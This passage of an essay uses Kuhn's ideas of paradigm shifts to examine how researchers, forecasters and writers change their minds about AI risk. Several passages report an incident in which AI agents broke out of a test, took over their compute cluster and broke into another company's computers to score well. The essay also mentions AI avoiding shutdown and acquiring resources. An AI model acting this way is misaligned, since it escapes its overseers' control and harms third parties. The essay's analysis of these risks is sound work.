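The change in how the writer sees AI is easier to miss. Publicly available models still behave well nearly all the time, but this no longer reassures the writer, who now calls their apparent alignment with what their makers want an "illusion" produced by layers of guardrails.

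In other respects the case fits Kuhn's description poorly. The writer had learned a lot of new information about both OpenAI's agents and the company's conduct. The writer already worked on AI safety and came away more confident that the work was worthwhile. The conversion was also incomplete, since the writer admits to being "still basically in denial" about the worst outcomes.

*Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (2026) describes the same incident, and here too conviction came before much of the evidence. The writer recalls being shaken on first hearing of the break-in and sitting curled up that evening. The writer learned only later of OpenAI's basic security errors, and that one group of agents had taken over the computing cluster it was running on. These facts strengthened the case, but they can't have caused the first reaction.

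By contrast, *The Education of a Doomer* (2026) describes a move from optimism about AI to extreme concern, one topic at a time, under headings such as economics, alignment and control. For each topic, the author sets out an old belief, the reasons for it and why it changed. The orderly layout may hide a more sudden change, since people tidy up their reasoning when they write, but nothing in the account requires a Gestalt switch to explain it.

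### LeCun, who did not switch

LeCun had much the same training as Hinton and Bengio and saw the same chatbots. He worked in Hinton's laboratory in Toronto in the 1980s and later with Bengio at Bell Labs. But in June 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous".

LeCun argues that language models, which learn mainly from text, lack a working model of the physical world and cannot plan properly, so making them bigger will not produce human-level intelligence. He also denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, and he expects engineers to build machines whose objectives include safety constraints. At the end of 2025 he left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs to build systems that learn how the world works.

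Hinton sees a chatbot that understands, while LeCun sees fluent language with little understanding behind it. Their disagreement is the closest parallel in the AI debate to Hanson's two astronomers at dawn. Three people who knew the technology about equally well drew different conclusions from the evidence of early 2023, so the evidence alone did not compel anyone to switch.

But the disagreement can be explained without a Gestalt switch, because LeCun rejects particular premises of Hinton's argument, above all that the present kind of system leads to superhuman intelligence. Researchers can test that premise by seeing what language models learn to do, whereas looking longer at the duck-rabbit can't show that it is really a rabbit. The July break-in also bears on LeCun's other argument, because agents can cause harm without wishing to dominate if trying to do well on a test is enough to make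 them break into another company's computers.

### Forecasts with dates on them

Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2023 that he used to think superhuman AI was 30 to 50 years away, or even further. He said this after he had changed his mind, and people often remember their past opinions as neater than they were, a problem that forecasts written down at the time don't have.

The forecasters who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* left such a record. The table gives their median dates for strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, equally well but faster and more cheaply. A forecaster considers the median date as likely to be too early as too late. The figures come from *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which the three forecasters wrote with two of their critics.

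| Forecaster | April 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

All three moved their dates two to four years later, which they attributed to events and to improvements in their forecasting model. A year later their organisation, the AI Futures Project, moved sharply the other way. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), every author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. That milestone is narrower than strong AGI, so the dates aren't directly comparable, but the shift towards earlier dates is clear.

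These are large changes, and the last came quickly. Throughout, though, the forecasters expected AI to transform the world, and changed only their estimates of when. In one year their dates got later, which someone telling the story from memory in late 2026 could easily leave out.

### Carlsmith on worry that people can see coming

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that each impressive new model made people more worried, including people who had expected it to be impressive. He argues that if they saw it coming, they should have been worried already.

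The argument relies on the rule of probability that a person's present credence should equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Carlsmith, writing when GPT-4 was new, imagines someone who is 80 per cent sure that a future GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, this person will put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent, and if not, at 10 per cent. Their present estimate should therefore be 0.8 × 50 plus 0.2 × 10, or 42 per cent. If they say 10 per cent today because GPT-6 feels far away, they are being inconsistent.

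This still allows a change whose direction is foreseeable. In an example Carlsmith borrows from the researcher Katja Grace, a passenger on a river boat thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall ahead. Any waterfall has a 10 per cent chance of being big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. The passenger should expect to pass no sign and become more worried, but the estimated risk would rise only from 8 to 10 per cent. In general, nobody should think there is more than a one in *x* chance that their credence will ever rise *x*-fold.

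Carlsmith uses himself as an example of the mistake. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent, and the chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then at 65 per cent. Together these estimates implied that if the systems did arrive, he would be about 92 per cent confident of avoiding catastrophe. He realised he would be far more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk.

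By this standard, Hinton did little wrong in 2023, because he had thought such machines were decades away and their abilities surprised him. The forum writer's case is harder to judge. If the writer's estimate of the risk rose from 10 per cent to 40, for example, the change was consistent only if they had previously seen at most a 25 per cent chance of ever becoming that worried. Someone who found the idea of an AI escaping from its test ridiculous would easily meet that condition. If the writer made a mistake, it was in earlier dismissing something that other people had described in advance.

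A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay correctly objected that nobody has well-defined probabilities for every belief they might hold in every possible future. Carlsmith largely agrees. He advises people who find that their old estimate was badly wrong to say "oops" and change it, without worrying about consistency with their past views.

The best reply to him is that seeing something can give people an understanding that argument did not, and Carlsmith provides most of the material for this reply. Carlsmith distinguishes believing something from what he calls realisation. A journalist may have the accurate casualty count, but Carlsmith trusts the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty means. Before he used a capable chatbot, he had somehow never pictured simply talking to an intelligent machine. People can't average over futures they can't imagine, just as Hanson's viewers who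 had seen only birds couldn't be expected to find the antelope.

This reply excuses less than it seems to. The forum writer could have asked in 2025, "How worried would I be if agents broke out of a test and into another company?" Answering that requires taking the question seriously, but no special experience. People who know that they lack some understanding can also give weight to the views of those who have it, as patients do with doctors. Experience can reasonably change what a danger means to someone, but it is a weaker excuse for a large change in how likely the danger seems when the person already expected the event that prompted the change.

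Carlsmith's experience is closer to a Gestalt switch than Hinton's or the forum writer's. In April 2023 he read a paper describing a simulated village of 25 AI characters, and at once felt more inclined to believe he was living in a simulation himself. He had been almost certain he would see such a thing eventually, so he learned almost nothing from the paper, yet the idea suddenly seemed real. Kuhn would have recognised this as a change of view without new data, but Carlsmith calls it an avoidable mistake.

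### How far to trust a convert

People who describe their own change of mind are the best source on what it felt like and which considerations they had in view, but they are less reliable about when it happened and what caused it. In 2023 Hinton said that AI systems were already very close to being more intelligent than people. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed, according to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*. The later remark could mean that he has revised his estimate again since 2023, or it could summarize how his view changed over his whole career.

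Converts are also an unrepresentative group. Someone who was as worried after the Hugging Face break-in as before it has little reason to write an essay about it, and LeCun's refusal to switch is well known only because he is famous. A collection of conversion stories therefore can't show how often people change their minds suddenly, or whether those who do are more likely to be right. Finding out would require asking a large group of researchers for their estimates every few months, starting before anyone knew which events would matter, and continuing to ask those whose estimates never changed.

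## Whether rival camps on AI risk behave like rival paradigms

The journalist Sigal Samuel used the duck-rabbit to describe a dispute about AI risk in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* (2025), an essay for Vox. She had been reading Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky has put the odds that superintelligence would kill everyone at 99.5 per cent, and Soares told her "above 95 percent". Samuel found the book's arguments compelling as she read, and she likened seeing AI this way to seeing the rabbit. When she turned to critics who expect AI to be a normal technology, like electricity, she saw the duck. Samuel trained in philosophy and can usually weigh an argument against its counterargument easily, but she found it hard to take both views seriously at once. She concluded that they were two worldviews, each with its own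 assumptions, values and ways of interpreting evidence.

Kuhn said that scientists cannot flip back and forth like this. But Samuel belonged to neither camp, and a juror who hears two good closing speeches may also agree with whichever lawyer spoke last. Samuel's difficulty in holding both views at once is better evidence, though it is evidence about a reader of the two camps' stories rather than about the camps' members.

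People in both camps describe their dispute as something like a clash of paradigms. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets out the critics' view. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they expect AI's effects to be large but gradual. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they call this view a worldview and the expectation of impending superintelligence another. The parts of each form "a tight bundle", so people who combine parts of both may contradict themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong about the whole bundle. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had already written in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that his side's biggest disagreement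 with them was "paradigmatic".

Alexander was referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. He expects this to begin within two to ten years and to produce models so capable that current estimates of what AI can't do will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed the subject in their original essay. They think most limits on the power of AI lie outside the system, in institutions, laws and slow adoption, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

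Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of the two sides talking past each other concerns human ability. They had argued that people are already close to the limit of what anyone can achieve at tasks such as forecasting. Alexander replied that there is no reason to expect evolution on the African savanna to have brought human forecasting to its peak. But Narayanan and Kapoor use "human ability" to mean what people can do with training and tools, which has grown enormously without any change in biology. The two sides were using one phrase in two senses, much as Copernicus and his critics did with "earth". Yet a few sentences are enough to explain the difference, and Narayanan and Kapoor report good results from eight to ten moderated conversations with people on the other side.

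The dispute over how fast people are adopting AI is closer to the duck-rabbit, because both sides look at the same product. Some point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it had apparently reached only 200 million a year later, and that almost a year after OpenAI released its slower "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of users tried them on any given day. They say each side seems to grow more certain as more evidence arrives. But much of the disagreement is about which number matters. If both sides distinguished access to a tool from reorganising work around it, they could measure each.

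### Eleven points of agreement

In July 2025 Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* group and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop hosted by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. The joint statement that Kapoor and colleagues published in November lists eleven points of agreement.

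Both sides thought that AI systems would soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks but might still fail in 2029 at a simple errand like booking a flight to Paris. Both want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and governments with enough expertise to follow the industry. They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with human values and expectations, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it autonomous control of critical systems.

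The most telling point is that Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. Kuhn's rival schools seldom agree in advance on what would defeat one of them. However, Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its surroundings, and they have argued that people won't necessarily know it has been built, even afterwards. The camps could therefore agree on the test but disagree about whether it had been met.

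Agreement doesn't make a forecast right, either. Both sides expected that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By August 2026, the forecaster Robert de Neufville had changed his mind about what AI can do, citing its solutions to important open problems in mathematics as a reason (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). The shared forecast already looks too slow, although mathematics isn't laboratory science. The *AI 2027* forecasters have since moved their dates sharply earlier, so a second workshop might well find the disagreement about the near future that the first one missed.

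### A forecasting contest

Narayanan and Kapoor also made a prediction that can be tested sooner, that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. They argued that much of what happens is unpredictable even in principle, and that good human forecasters have already removed most of the avoidable error. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander wrote that he had thought about this prediction longer than any other of theirs without finding a decisive refutation, and called it "a great test case". He said that if AI forecasting levelled off near the best humans, he would take more seriously the idea that other AI skills, such as persuasion, might do the same, but that Narayanan and Kapoor should worry if it went far beyond them. He expected a decisive answer within two years.

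The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The table shows the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
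| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that either side was better (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot, but professionals filled only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Other comparisons also suggest that AI is catching up with the best human forecasters. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September, and AFP reported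 that another took second place. In July, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot only a 15 per cent chance of winning.

The prediction has survived so far, because AI has only matched human forecasters, not outperformed them. But AI closed a gap of 20 points in about a year, which is some evidence against the view that the human level is close to a ceiling. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander (2026) put the chance that AI would go far beyond top humans at about 70 per cent. Even then the lead might look modest. He roughly estimated that when a market gives a 50 per cent chance to an event that will in fact happen, the best possible forecaster would on average give it between 54 and 62 per cent. The two sides would do well to agree beforehand on whether that would be "meaningfully" better.

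Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 clarification makes their prediction harder to refute. They stress that human ability includes skill with tools, including AI, so better AI can raise the scores of both humans and AI. If people who consult an AI forecaster count as the human team, that team should rarely do much worse than the AI alone. The original wording provides a better test because it allows the human team only "simple automated tools".

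Daniel Reeves, who coauthored an early study of prediction markets, also doubts how much the contest can show. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), he expects less progress than Alexander does, but he also thinks Alexander would concede too much to the normal-technology camp if forecasting turned out to have a ceiling. Sports leagues, for instance, deliberately keep games uncertain, so a limit on predicting games is little evidence of a limit on doing research.

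Still, the two camps judge forecasts in the same way. In 2021, well before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo predicted in detail what the years to 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions eerily accurate and say that his social ones mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. Nardo (2026) reaches nearly the same verdict in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, posted on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind a year later when the results changed, although he now also works with a company that sells AI forecasts.

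### Eighty hours of argument

The joint statement came from a handful of well-known writers who had chosen to cooperate. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a more systematic attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute, which in 2023 brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, and paid them to look for the sources of their disagreement. The worried participants were all specialists in AI or its risks, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

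Neither group moved much towards the other. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The researchers defined this as human extinction or a comparably drastic and lasting collapse.

People who understood each other perfectly and reasoned in the same way could still finish the project far apart if they started with estimates this different, so what looks like incommensurability here may not be. In odds, the two estimates are 1 to 4 and about 1 to 830, which differ by a factor of roughly 200. To reach the worried group's estimate, a sceptic would need almost eight independent findings, each twice as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't, and discussion alone was unlikely to supply them.

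The participants seemed to understand each other, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also searched for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups' estimates closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

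People shouldn't expect their own estimates to move in a particular direction, but they can expect other people's to, which is why they can expect such a question to narrow the gap. Suppose a worried person at 20 per cent would go up to 25 if the evaluator found these abilities and down to 15 if it didn't, and considers the two results equally likely. A sceptic who gives the finding only a 10 per cent chance will expect the worried person to end up at 0.1 × 25 plus 0.9 × 15, or 16 per cent. The study's actual cruxes had smaller effects than this invented one. One of the strongest would close only about 1 percentage point of a 20-point gap.

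So the disagreement was mostly about what happens after 2030. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years, and included a large fall in population or very low well-being among the bad outcomes, the medians were 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the worried group. The two groups differ by a factor of more than 150 about this century but are fairly close about the next ten centuries, at least for this broader set of harms, so they can hardly be living in different worlds. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group put more trust in theoretical arguments about systems that don't exist yet.

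The difference in trust is the most Kuhnian part of the result, because it resembles Kuhn's later account of scientists who share values but weigh them differently. No single finding will remove it. The same dispute appears in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), where Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and vague theoretical arguments where a reader would expect evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that nobody can observe a superintelligence before someone builds one. Both points are reasonable, but they don't settle how much a good theoretical argument should count.

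Later results give the sceptics, who assumed slow change, a reason to expect faster change. In an earlier tournament run by the same institute, superforecasters had given an average 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, likewise found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous eighteen months of progress more than AI experts had. However, a person can accept that progress is fast and still think that people will keep control of the result.

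The participants in that study knew the arguments, but many AI researchers don't. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, found that their answers formed two clusters. One treats AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Of all respondents, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though the two views sound like the duck and the rabbit. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas.

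Field concluded that advocates of AI safety should explain their basic concepts better. His survey can't show how much this would help, because people who aren't worried have little reason to read about the subject. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study had 80 hours to learn the arguments and stayed sceptical. Unfamiliarity may explain some of the division among AI experts generally, but not why well-informed people still disagree so much.

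### Whether there is a paradigm to switch from

A revolution in Kuhn's sense requires an established paradigm. Many AI safety researchers think their field doesn't have one. If they are right, the dispute is more like optics before Newton than astronomy after Copernicus. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, called the field preparadigmatic in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) because its researchers don't share a way of framing the problem. He said newcomers must therefore choose their own approach and spend a lot of effort explaining it. The field also lacks an equivalent of Newton's *Opticks*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu consider the book by Yudkowsky and Soares the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, but they think the case it makes is poor.

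Thomas Kwa, another AI safety researcher, argues on LessWrong that this advice misreads Kuhn. An approach becomes a paradigm by solving a few problems that people in rival schools already consider important. He concludes that researchers who want a paradigm should find out which problems their rivals care about and solve some of them, instead of explaining their own framework until everyone agrees. Kwa is right about Kuhn, who held that a paradigm begins as an achievement.

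Adam Shimi, who studied how alignment researchers come to know things, questioned whether the field should be trying to converge. In *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he argued that the field had too few approaches and that mentors steered newcomers towards the existing ones. He set up a programme called Refine to produce new ones. Seeking more approaches makes sense if nobody yet knows which will work, since a field that settles early on a mistaken one may stop looking. The drawback is that everyone keeps starting again, as in early optics.

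Others think a paradigm is already forming. Eleni Angelou's *Emerging Paradigms* (2023), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats AI safety as a case of a new science taking shape. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey makes a stronger claim about one branch, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks compute their answers. Sharkey says the field inherited much of its paradigm from neuroscience and has already gone through more than one wave of research. The dominant method at the time broke a network's internal activity into large numbers of simple features. Anomalies had accumulated, and Sharkey proposed breaking down the network's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, instead.

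This is the best candidate for a Kuhnian crisis in AI safety research, but an ordinary comparison of methods helped cause it. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that the feature-based method was worse than a much simpler one at detecting harmful requests, and gave the feature-based work lower priority. Supporters of either method could understand that result. The crisis also had little to do with how dangerous AI is. Researchers could change their method without changing their estimate of the risk, and vice versa.

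AI safety research also differs from the fields Kuhn studied because it aims to make something safe. Shimi pointed out in *On Solving Problems Before They Appear* (2021) that it therefore lacks the usual ways of learning. A physicist can observe the thing to be explained, and an engineer can build a prototype and see how it breaks, but alignment researchers want to solve the problem before the most dangerous systems exist. Such a field can make progress without agreeing on a theory. The two sides of the joint statement disagree about whether superintelligence is coming, but both want safeguards that would still work if alignment failed.

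At the end of *Structure*, Kuhn contrasts scientists with engineers and doctors, who have to take on urgent problems whether or not they have the tools to solve them. Scientists can put such a problem aside and work on one they expect to solve, and Kuhn thought this was partly why normal science advances so quickly. AI safety researchers have less of that freedom, because companies are building more capable systems while the field is still arguing about its foundations.
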